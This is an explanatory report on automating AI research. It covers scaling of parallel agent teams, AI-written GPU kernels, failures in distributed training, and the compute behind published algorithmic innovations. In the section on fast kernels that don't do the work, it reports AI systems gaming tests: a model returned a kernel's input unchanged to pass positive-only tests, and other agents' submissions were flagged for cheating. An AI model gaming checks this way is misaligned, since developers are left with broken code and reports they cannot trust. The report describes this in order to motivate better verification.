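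In development tests, the best way for agents to share findings was to copy every finding into each agent's own workspace. Agents that had to search a shared database by keyword missed results they didn't know to look for.

The methods transferred only partly. The agents had developed them on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming datasets, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's judgments.

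Working in parallel on small models can also mislead the whole team. Approaches that used reinforcement learning mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough, though they might have worked on larger ones.

### From one agent to a hundred

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. He also suggests studying the history of the NanoGPT speedrun, where improvements that work independently could have been found at the same time, while those that depend on each other probably had to come in sequence.

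*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study close to the first proposal. The researchers gave agents 12 automatically scored tasks, including machine learning, faster code for AI chips, and formal mathematics. Each agent used a model with 27 billion parameters and ran for 12 hours. Some agents worked alone, and the researchers kept the best result. Others worked in teams that shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles.

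Adding more independent agents soon brought diminishing returns. Depending on the task, 20 agents achieved 60 to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Larger teams could do better, but on all four tasks with very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 on all four of these tasks, by 8 to 30%. They also beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks.

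Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple formula:

expected best score = average score + a × standard deviation

The value of a depends on the number of separate attempts. For normally distributed scores, it is 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On one task, classifying the nodes of a network, a team costs ten times as much as an agent but has a much higher average score.

| Attempt | Average score | Standard deviation | Attempts with 100 agents | Predicted best score |
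|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 81.7 |
| Team of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 92.1 |

The formula predicted a 13% advantage for teams on this task, and the measured advantage was 17%. The formula was less accurate on tasks where scores were far from a bell curve, and it predicted the wrong direction on three of the 12 tasks.

In Trammell's terms, splitting 100 agents into small teams is a modest improvement in parallelization technology, because it makes the same number of agents more useful. But the teams don't learn from each other, so they can repeat one another's work, and returns still diminish. Going from ten teams to 1,000 would only roughly double the gain from keeping the best result.

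On the network task, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while using two agents together for 6 hours, at the same cost, raised it by 5.4 points. This result contrasts with *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that for many problems, including reasoning and decision making, progress needs more sequential computation and can't come from parallel computation alone. Current agents may be bad at using long sessions, in which case better agents would benefit more from extra time.

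Other results depend heavily on the task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks, by 21% on one of them. They did no better on the fourth, which is based on nanochat and Karpathy's autoresearch loop and is the closest of the four to improving a language model's training. Progress still leveled off when agents could communicate.

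Giving agents specialized roles can help. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents wrote faster programs for AI chips when they shared findings and had specialized roles. Their programs took 2 to 28% less time to run than those from agents working independently, and 1 to 34% less than those from agents that shared findings without specialized roles. But more organization doesn't always help. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, teams did worse when a manager assigned all the work.

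None of these studies shows what would happen with a million automated researchers. *AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula for performance based on the number of agents and the time they have, with diminishing returns to both. The formula approaches a perfect score as the number of agents grows, however little time they have. Trammell rejects this kind of assumption, and a good fit to small teams can't confirm it. The tasks also had quick automatic scoring, and each agent had its own computing environment. The results are therefore better evidence about how hard it is to coordinate agents than about sharing a fixed number of chips between their experiments.

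### What copies do better, and where they think alike

Automated researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. A company can start a new copy with everything an existing one knows about a project, whereas a new employee may need months to learn it. Copies can also read each other's complete experiment logs and code. Trammell expects easier coordination to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. He adds that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't leave to start competing companies.

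These advantages don't help when a task can't be divided. Course slides from UT Austin describe a group of agents trying to fix an operating-system kernel that won't start. Every agent sees the same first failure, edits the same code and undoes the others' work. Adding agents makes this worse unless each has a different component or failure to work on.

Copies also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell argues that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The formula for the best of many attempts gives a rough estimate of how much this similarity reduces the gain from running many copies. Suppose part of each copy's result comes from assumptions that all the copies share, and the rest is independent. If the correlation between results is ρ, the gain from picking the best one is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5,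 picking the best of 100 copies gains about as much as picking the best of 16 independent researchers. At 0.9, it gains less than picking the best of three.

Nobody has measured this correlation for frontier AI research, but developers can probably lower it. Anthropic's nine agents stayed more varied when they were assigned directions, and Trammell expects that fine-tuning could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. A company could also use models from different developers. But instructions can only spread copies across directions somebody has already thought of, and an assumption that all the copies share may keep any of them from trying the experiment that would disprove it.

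## Automating kernels, distributed training and debugging

Faster code lets the same chips run more experiments. If training code runs 25% faster, a cluster that used to finish 100 experiments a week finishes 125. The full-scale run in the hypothetical 100-day research cycle also drops from 50 days to 40. Better forecasts, better-chosen experiments and parallel tests do not shorten that run. Speeding up code is also mostly engineering, which AI systems already do well, so it is the most direct way to turn research labor into experimental compute.

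### Kernels and the limits of a chip

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Training a language model means running the same few dozen kernels millions of times. A kernel's speed has two limits: how fast the chip does arithmetic, and how fast it moves numbers between its memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. Engineers combine them in the roofline model:

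time ≥ max(operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

This example uses a hypothetical chip that each second does 1,000 trillion operations and moves 4 trillion bytes. The matrices in this table have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and each number takes up two bytes.

| Task | Arithmetic (microseconds) | Memory (microseconds) | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two matrices | 137 | 25 | 137 |
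| Add two matrices | 0.02 | 25 | 25 |
| Multiply, then add a third matrix, in two kernels | | | 162 |
| The same in one kernel | 137 | 34 | 137 |

Addition leaves the arithmetic circuits idle more than 99.9% of the time. Fusion, which combines the two steps in one kernel, saves 25 microseconds because the product doesn't have to go to memory and back. Much of kernel engineering is finding such savings.

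Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a run spends on the model's own computation. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 38 to 43% for its largest model. At 40%, perfect code could make a run at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. That speedup would cut the 90 days of tests and training in the 100-day cycle to 36, and with instant coding the whole cycle would be 2.8 times as fast. Real code can't reach this limit because some operations are limited by memory and chips have to wait for each other. Small experiments often have more room to improve because they use chips less efficiently than large runs. One that runs at 20% utilization could become up to five times as fast.

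This ceiling assumes the same number of operations at the same precision. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, so lower precision raises the peak rate. A better algorithm or a smaller model needs fewer operations. But these changes can alter what the model learns, so a developer has to test them by training a model, whereas a kernel that gives the same output as the old one needs only a quick check.

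In the economic model of labor and compute, faster code counts as extra compute. At r = −0.4, making code run 2.5 times as fast would raise the ceiling on the pace of progress from 5.7 to about 14 times today's pace. That would meet Davidson's definition of a software intelligence explosion if progress stayed near the ceiling.

### Write, check, time, revise

Kernels suit automation because a computer can check and time each attempt. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system that writes kernels for the company's ad-ranking models. A language model writes a kernel, and the system compares its output with that of ordinary code in PyTorch, the most common library for neural networks. The system scores a correct kernel by dividing PyTorch's running time by the kernel's, and scores a wrong one zero. It then adds measurements of where the time went to the next prompt and continues the search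 from an earlier version. Meta reports kernels 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions, and says that development now takes hours instead of weeks.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, is a harder test, with 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. It uses the roofline model to estimate the shortest possible running time for each problem. In *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, more than a thousand agents running Claude Opus 5.5 worked on these problems, and their kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's PyTorch baseline.

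| Problems | Number | Average speed-up | Approximate speed-up at the hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 4.0 | 10 |
| Several operations combined | 82 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Low-precision arithmetic | 33 | 9.2 | 38 |

The limits are far above 2.5 because the baseline code uses the chip much less efficiently than a tuned training run does. The agents did worst on full layers and plain matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a language model.

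On one low-precision problem, the best kernel was running at 9.7 times the baseline speed when the system assigned an agent to replace its attention code with a new design. The agent's first attempt ran at only 1.5 times the baseline. A second agent found the cause and reached 7.1, and a third combined the new design with parts of the best kernel and reached 14.0. The final kernel, at 27.4, descends from the slow first attempt. A loop like Karpathy's, which discards every edit that doesn't improve the score, would have discarded that attempt. However, the best kernel that didn't descend from it reached 24.9, so keeping it added only about 10% to the final speed.

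Extra agents helped less than their number suggests. Measured by the benchmark's score, the first 2% of attempts produced 81% of the total gain. Early in the run, agents also queued for chips that were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent held a chip while it compiled code and started up. After a restart that moved compilation elsewhere and made several other changes, the same chips tested 3.6 times as many kernels per hour. AI agents make such fixes and people approve them, so this is a small example of automated researchers removing a bottleneck in their own work. Each kernel still needs a timed run on a real chip. Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements limits the search more than the number of agents does, although they haven't tested this by varying the number of agents.

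In a comparison of search methods, Claude chose which kernel to develop next and beat a fixed rule on 35 of 38 problems in the same amount of time, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. With equal numbers of attempts, it did better on only 15 of the 38.

### Fast kernels that don't do the work

A search that rewards speed also produces kernels that exploit flaws in the tests. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel problems. One problem asks for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test data contained only positive numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged. It passed the test and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

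Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with negative, larger and smaller numbers. To make the baseline fairer, they also turned on a standard PyTorch setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster on modern chips with little loss of accuracy. With both changes, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88, and none of the seven models tested beat PyTorch on average. On problems that combine several operations, nearly all of the drop came from the new baseline, which cut the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it further to 0.85.

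Automated kernel writing may still be useful despite these results, because a developer can keep PyTorch's version wherever the new kernel is slower, and GPT-5.5's kernels were faster on about half of the single operations. The models also had five tries each but couldn't test and revise their code. But agents that do revise their code also cheat. In NVIDIA's own trial of SOL-ExecBench, automatic checks flagged 14.5% of an agent's submissions. Abundant automated labor can also be used to write better checks, which are needed because the typical kernel from Amazon's agents is about 7,000 lines long and no person can review thousands of them.

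### From a faster kernel to a faster model

Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up. This is strong evidence that AI systems have become much better at optimization, but the starting code is unoptimized. If such code used 0.5% of a chip's peak rate, a 52-fold gain would bring it to 26%. A production run already at 40% can't speed up nearly as much.

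Speedups are much smaller on code that experts have already tuned. Attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each token to others, is one of the most heavily optimized kernels in AI. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) let an agent work on it for seven days on NVIDIA's B200 chip. The agent explored more than 500 ideas, and its kernel beat NVIDIA's by at most 3.5% and the best open-source one by at most 10.5%. Adapting the kernel to a common variant of attention took another 30 minutes. On GatedDeltaNet, a newer alternative to attention, the same system produced code that ran up to 4.1 times as fast as an existing library. This is probably because engineers had spent less time tuning that library.

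A faster kernel also speeds up only its own share of the work. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve made an important kernel for training Gemini, Google's main language model, 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. One percent of a very large run is still a lot of compute, and the search took days instead of weeks of expert effort. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

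Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this loss across whole models in *FastKernels*. They had five agents replace the kernels that companies use to run finished models, then put the winning kernels into 11 models. Four of the agents wrote kernels that were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast in isolation, but no agent made the models more than 1.25 times as fast on average. Language models stayed within 6% of their speed with the existing code.

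| Work | Starting code | Speed-up of the optimized part | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training task | unoptimized | about 52× | about 52× |
| Oliaro and colleagues | kernels in commercial use | 1.6–6.6× | at most 1.25× |
| Google DeepMind | kernel tuned by experts | 1.23× | 1.01× |
| Chen and colleagues | attention tuned by experts | at most 1.035× | not measured |

Installing the winning kernels together was a separate problem, and only 22 of 110 attempts worked without changes. Some sets crashed, and others passed every individual test but made an image generator produce only texture. KDA, the best agent overall, used the same Claude model as another agent but added planning and review. Its kernels were no faster in isolation, but they worked in all 11 models, while the other agent's worked in six. More careful engineering, which abundant labor could supply,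 may therefore recover some of the loss. These tests cover running models, not training them, so they are only indirect evidence about training speed.

### Training across thousands of chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups then average the weight changes they compute. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices between chips, which have to exchange results within every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next.

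All three make chips wait. In a simple pipeline with p stages that divides each batch into m pieces, the idle share of the time is:

idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With eight stages, chips are idle 47% of the time with eight pieces and 11% with 56, but smaller pieces can make each kernel less efficient. Engineers also try to overlap communication with arithmetic. If a training step needs 10 seconds of arithmetic and 4 seconds of communication, doing one after the other takes 14 seconds. Overlapping them completely takes 10 seconds, and faster communication would not shorten the step further.

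Automated researchers should be well suited to choosing the best combination, because it is a search problem with a clear score, the time per step. Measuring that time is difficult because timing a plan for 8,000 chips requires all 8,000, if only for a few minutes, and network congestion may not appear on a smaller cluster. Agents could use simulations and small tests to narrow the options, but single-chip tests can mislead. Oliaro and colleagues note that a kernel 1.5 times as fast on one chip can still slow down a model that runs on several.

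### Failures, restarts and silent errors

In training runs on thousands of chips, something breaks every few hours. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3's largest model on about 16,000 GPUs. It traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. After each failure, the run restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

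Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 10 minutes and takes 6 minutes to restart. Each failure then wastes 11 minutes on average: 5 minutes of lost training plus the restart. With a failure every three hours, the run loses about 6% of its time. A run on ten times as many chips, with the same failure rate per chip, would fail every 19 minutes and lose more than half its time. Engineers therefore have to keep improving reliability just to make larger runs possible.

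Ordinary software already handles most recovery from failures during training. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days of one training run, and the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Perfect recovery would have made the run at most 1.11 times as fast. A smaller developer with less mature software might gain more.

Silent errors can waste much more compute, because the run continues with nobody aware of the problem. Hugging Face restarted its training of SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens because a bug in its tensor parallelism had given chips the same random seed when they should have had different ones. Training looked normal, and the team noticed a problem only because the model scored worse than an older, smaller one. An automated researcher could test the code for such bugs before a run began, and it could read every log and compare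 each run with earlier ones around the clock. But some errors are too small to see in a short test and do damage only as they build up over weeks.

There is little evidence that agents reduce these losses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says AI systems could help monitor and troubleshoot training runs, but that data on how well they do it are limited. The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed widely about how much removing bugs would speed up experiments. A developer could get better evidence by inserting known faults into small training runs and measuring how long people and agents take to find them.

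### Gains that run out and gains that return

Utilization can't exceed 100%, so speedups to a fixed training program on fixed chips eventually run out. Starting from 40%, ten successive relative gains of 10% would pass that limit. Better algorithms, by contrast, have no known limit close to today's level.

In practice, kernels have to be optimized again and again. *KernelEvolve* notes that new chips arrive every 12 to 18 months and make old optimizations obsolete, and that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write each kernel for each type of chip. Automated engineers could tune the code within days of a chip's arrival, giving the developer more useful compute from each generation. But this mostly gains performance that people would have reached later. In a software-only intelligence explosion there would be no new chips, so these repeated gains would stop.

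New model designs would still need new kernels, so automation could affect which ideas succeed. Microsoft AI, for example, rejected the design with experts in every layer because it trained more slowly on the company's hardware, even though it was slightly better per unit of computation. An automated engineer might have removed the slowdown in a few days, and made the design worth using, if poorly tuned kernels were the cause. If the cause was communication between chips, better code might have recovered only part of the lost speed.

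## What researchers with little compute have contributed

Universities have many skilled AI researchers but few chips, so their record is a rough natural experiment in what research labor can achieve with little compute. If methods developed on a few GPUs are regularly used in the largest models, finding improvements may not require large experiments.

### The compute gap between universities and companies

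*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions and found that a typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. Shared campus clusters usually have a few hundred GPUs, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), and researchers often wait a long time for their turn. By comparison, Microsoft AI's full-scale run used about 8,000 GPUs.

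Published papers show a similar pattern. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted hardware details from papers at three leading language-processing conferences. Among 2025 papers that gave enough detail, the median used hardware capable of 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to four A100 chips. That was about 14 times the 2020 figure, mostly because chips were newer and more papers used three to eight GPUs at once. Only 12% of the papers that reported a GPU count used more than eight.

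*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that academics led about three quarters of the papers on large general-purpose models at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, while Epoch AI identified none from universities.

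Papers that use more compute don't get proportionally more citations. From 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most hardware had at least 84% of the computing capacity that Chen and colleagues measured, but only about 30% of the citations. However, citations mostly measure other researchers' interest, and a widely cited method may never improve a frontier model.

### Thirty-six innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

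*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting compute. Barnett cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the operations needed to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

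The last column of this table converts some of his estimates into time on eight H100s at 40% utilization.

| Innovation | Year | Where | Operations | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (a way to split text into tokens) | 2015 | university | 9 × 10^18 | 47 minutes |
| AdamW | 2017 | university | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.5 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | company | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
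| FlashAttention | 2022 | university | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | company | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | company | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.8 years |

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to hardware as fast as eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of them. Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 operations, or about a week on eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

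Barnett applies the limits on operations and hardware speed separately, but a small research group faces both at once. Nine of the innovations took almost no operations, mostly because they are faster ways to do the same calculation. But five of those nine needed hardware as fast as 16 or more H100s, because they concern training on many chips. Applying both limits to his table leaves about 14 of the 36 innovations, or 39%.

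Universities developed only five of those 14, and seven of the full 36. Company researchers found most of the innovations that needed little compute, including the transformer, which they developed on a single machine with eight GPUs. This supports the idea that small experiments can lead to large improvements, but also suggests that working at a company helps in ways the compute figures don't measure. For example, company researchers may know more about which problems matter in large models.

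Newer innovations took much more compute. All eight from 2024 took more than the GPT-2 cap would allow. Among innovations that took more than a negligible number of operations, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing speed that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations. Easy ideas may be running out, but researchers may also be doing larger experiments because they have more chips. Barnett notes that they could probably have used less compute.

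### FlashAttention and AdamW

Tri Dao and four other university researchers developed FlashAttention in 2022, on hardware about as fast as eight A100s. Attention compares every token with every other, so a text of 8,192 tokens produces a table of 67 million scores for each of the model's attention heads (parts that each do their own comparison). Ordinary code writes the scores to the chip's main memory, reads them back to turn them into weights, writes the weights, and reads those back. On the hypothetical chip from the roofline example, these four transfers take about 134 microseconds, while the arithmetic for a typical head takes 34. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory, so it never writes the full table to main memory.

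FlashAttention computes the same result as ordinary attention apart from rounding, so Meta could adopt it for its Llama models after checking only its speed and accuracy. Developers of large models have adopted other university research on efficient code in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 uses warp specialization, a technique for dividing work within a GPU. Academics published the technique in 2014 and tested it on hardware less than a two-hundredth as fast as one H100.

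AdamW does change what a model learns. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, at the University of Freiburg, noticed that the usual way of adding weight decay to Adam shrank some weights less than intended, because Adam rescales every update according to the size of recent ones. They fixed this by shrinking the weights separately from Adam's update. They tested AdamW on small image classifiers, and it later became the standard optimizer for large language models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers gained confidence in it at scale over years of training larger models, not from any single experiment, and the 1.5 hours in the table excludes those runs.

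### Muon, from a speed contest to Kimi K2

Muon's history is better documented. Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed it in 2024 for the NanoGPT speedrun. A few directions usually dominate the update to a weight matrix, so the model learns slowly in the others. Muon gives every direction about the same strength. If an update has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon changes both to about 1. This adds less than 1% to the computation in a typical run.

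In October 2024, switching from AdamW to Muon made the record run 1.35 times as fast. This is unusually good evidence because anyone in the contest who could tune AdamW to do as well could have taken the record back. Seven different researchers set the next 12 records, and all of them kept Muon. With Muon, Jordan's group also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to match the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark in 10 hours on eight H100s, compared with 13.3 hours for AdamW. They didn't know whether Muon would work for models with tens of billions of parameters.

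Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, then tried to scale Muon up. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, they found that its advantage shrank with larger models and more data. In an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Muon learned faster than AdamW at first, but some weights kept growing until they threatened the model's performance. Adding weight decay solved the problem. The team also found that the size of Muon's updates depended on the shape of each weight matrix, and added a correction for this. PyTorch now includes Muon and offers the correction as an option.

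With these changes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss in models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. Moonshot then used it to train Moonlight, which has 2.24 billion active parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 7.7 × 10^22 operations, or about 53,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization. Jordan's largest test took 80 H100-hours.

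Moonshot later used Muon for its much larger Kimi K2, and Z.ai used it for GLM-4.5. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested Muon on two models with 30 and 72 billion total parameters, using up to about 5 × 10^22 operations. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both. Unlike AdamW, it also kept improving with larger batches, which let a developer spread a run over more chips.

So a small group found the idea, but a company had to find and fix the problems that appeared in longer runs. Some of that work took little enough compute that a well-equipped university group could have done it. Excluding the search for AdamW's settings, training five models with each optimizer took about 1.4 × 10^21 operations in total, which is less than training GPT-2 took. Training Moonlight took more than 50 times as much.

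### Speedups that shrink as models grow

Many optimizers have looked good in small tests but helped less in larger ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compared new optimizers with a carefully tuned AdamW. The speedups were smaller than the optimizers' inventors had claimed, and they shrank as models grew, to only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon was among the fastest optimizers tested, so its advantage may also shrink at larger sizes.

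Moonshot's fitted curves, where C is training compute, point in the same direction:

Muon: loss = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

AdamW: loss = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

Muon starts with a lower loss, but AdamW's loss falls slightly faster as compute grows. If Muon needs 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss at one size, these curves imply that it needs 62% with 100 times as much compute and 74% with 10,000 times as much. But the slopes differ so little that imperfect tuning or noise could explain the difference. Moonshot did tune AdamW with a systematic search.

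Moonshot also trained a copy of Moonlight with AdamW and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon model scored 37.2 to AdamW's 29.3 on a programming test, but only 60.4 to 60.2 on a test of general knowledge. At that point in training, neither model's learning rate had fallen to its minimum. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* warns that such comparisons can mislead, because the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as the learning rate falls. Companies consider Muon worth using, but the published evidence doesn't show whether it saves about half of the compute for a large run or closer to a tenth.

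### What the record leaves out

These histories include only successes, which is the biggest problem with drawing conclusions from them. Barnett counts the experiments in the papers that introduced adopted methods, leaving out failed projects and unreported tests. Hao and colleagues surveyed researchers about 140 of their papers, and 46% said they had used more GPUs than their paper stated, with some explaining that they had run experiments that weren't in the final version. If 1,000 similar projects failed for every one as successful as AdamW, the field used about 1,000 times as much compute per success as the table suggests.

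The catalog also leaves out the many methods that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish, and outsiders can't tell whether those took more or less compute to find. Open developers also tend to cite their own research. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3.

Counting innovations gives minor and major improvements equal weight. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the progress came from two improvements whose value grows with scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The original transformer experiments took 4 × 10^19 operations, while the Chinchilla study took about 2,600 times as many. The two largest gains therefore show no consistent pattern in how much compute the research used, though smaller experiments might have been enough for the Chinchilla correction.

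University research also depends on large runs that companies have already paid for. Meta's Llama models appear most often in the papers collected by Hao and colleagues, and only 13% of the papers study pretraining. A group with four GPUs can fine-tune or analyze a model that it could not have trained. This weakens the claim that universities make progress without large runs. The dependence matters less for automated researchers inside an AI company, which would have the company's best models and its unpublished results. But if the company stopped training larger models, these researchers would eventually have less new material to study.

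University researchers also tend to choose questions they can study with the hardware they have, so their successes show that many useful questions need little compute, but not that every important question does.

### Many automated researchers with a few chips each

Suppose a company divides 100,000 H100s among 12,500 automated researchers, eight each. In about a week, each researcher could finish a project that uses as much compute as training GPT-2 did. Testing a promising idea at the scale of Moonlight's training run would use as much compute as about 40 of these projects. The table compares the compute needed for the larger tests with the cluster's total compute for a week.

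| Share of projects that go on to a larger test | Larger tests per week | Compute for larger tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12 or 13 | 4% of a week's total |
| 1% | 125 | 40% |
| 5% | 625 | 200% |

The company could very easily confirm one idea in 1,000, but confirming one in 20 would take twice the compute it has. The value of having many researchers therefore depends on how well they screen ideas before asking for a larger test. If they passed every result with less than a 5% probability of arising by luck, about 5% of useless ideas would get through, which is already too many to test at larger scale. Repeating each promising experiment independently would reduce this to about 0.25% and add only about 5% to the compute for small projects.

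Researchers can't learn which speedups shrink as models grow by repeating a test at one size, so they would still need tests at several sizes. Moonlight was also far smaller than a frontier model, so a method that passed a test at that size could still fail in a full-scale run.

Automated researchers with few chips should do best on improvements like FlashAttention, which they can check without training a model. They would struggle to improve training across many chips because they couldn't test their changes.

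In Prime Intellect's optimizer contest, agents ran about 10,000 small experiments on the kind of problem that led to Muon, using 14,000 hours on H200s, a newer chip than the H100. The best result reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Muon's gain was much larger, but the agents started from a record that people had already improved many times, so fewer easy gains were left. The result shows that agents can extend a well-studied line of research with small experiments, but not that they can make an advance as large as Muon.

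## Shifting research toward directions that need less compute

University researchers with four GPUs tend to choose questions they can answer with four GPUs. A company with abundant automated researchers and a fixed stock of chips would have a similar reason to change what it studies. It could work less on ideas that need large training runs and more on ideas that need a lot of thought but little compute.

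### Directed technical change

In 1932 the economist John Hicks proposed that when the relative prices of inputs change, people invent ways of "economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". In *Localized and Biased Technologies*, Acemoglu (2014) traces how later economists developed this into the theory of directed technical change, in which inventors choose what kind of technology to improve. If automated researchers make labor cheap, compute becomes expensive by comparison, so Hicks's idea predicts more research into methods that save compute.

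In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu describes two opposing effects on research. The price effect favors inventions that use scarce inputs, while the market size effect favors inventions that use abundant ones, because they can be used more widely. The elasticity of substitution between the inputs determines which effect is stronger. If it is below 1, research goes into getting more from the scarce input, which for an AI company short of compute would mean more informative experiments and faster code. If it is above 1, research goes into getting more from the abundant input, for example through better tools for automated researchers. In the model, both kinds of invention raise the value of labor relative to compute. Research should therefore adapt to abundant labor whichever estimate of the elasticity is right, but the size of the benefit depends on the elasticity.

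The theory assumes that there are suitable methods to find. Acemoglu discusses a 1969 argument by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz that knowledge about one technique often doesn't help with others. Research on tractors, for example, does little for farms that have no machinery. Similarly, what AI companies have learned about large training runs may not help much with labor-heavy research. Neglected directions may have easy improvements left, but automated researchers would have less knowledge to build on.

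Jones's explanation for why bottlenecks weaken in the long run also relies on switching between techniques. Growiec (2006) showed that Jones's result holds only if ideas that make labor more productive are statistically independent of ideas that make capital more productive. If they are dependent, the long-run result can be a CES function instead of a Cobb-Douglas one, and the ceiling on progress may return. Nobody knows whether the two kinds of idea are independent in AI research.

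### A laboratory with two kinds of project

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and 10 researcher-months of labor. A type-A project uses 10 units of compute and one researcher-month, and yields 5 points of progress. A type-B project uses one unit of compute and 10 researcher-months, and yields 2 points. The table shows the best plan as labor grows and compute stays the same.

| Researcher-months | Type-A projects | Type-B projects | Points |
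|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 9 | 9 | 63 |
| 500 | 5 | 49 | 123 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

With 100 times the labor, a laboratory that kept doing type-A projects would still get 50 points, because it has only enough compute for ten of them. Switching to type-B projects would raise the total to 200 points. Compute would then limit progress again, so even 1,000 times the original labor would not raise the total further.

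Output quadruples because type B yields 2 points per unit of compute and type A yields 0.5. If a type-B project yielded less than 0.5 points, the laboratory would never switch completely, however cheap labor became. To exceed 200 points, it would need a third kind of project. If each project of this kind used a tenth of a unit of compute and 100 months of labor to yield one point, the ceiling would rise to 1,000 points, but reaching it would take 10,000 times the original labor.

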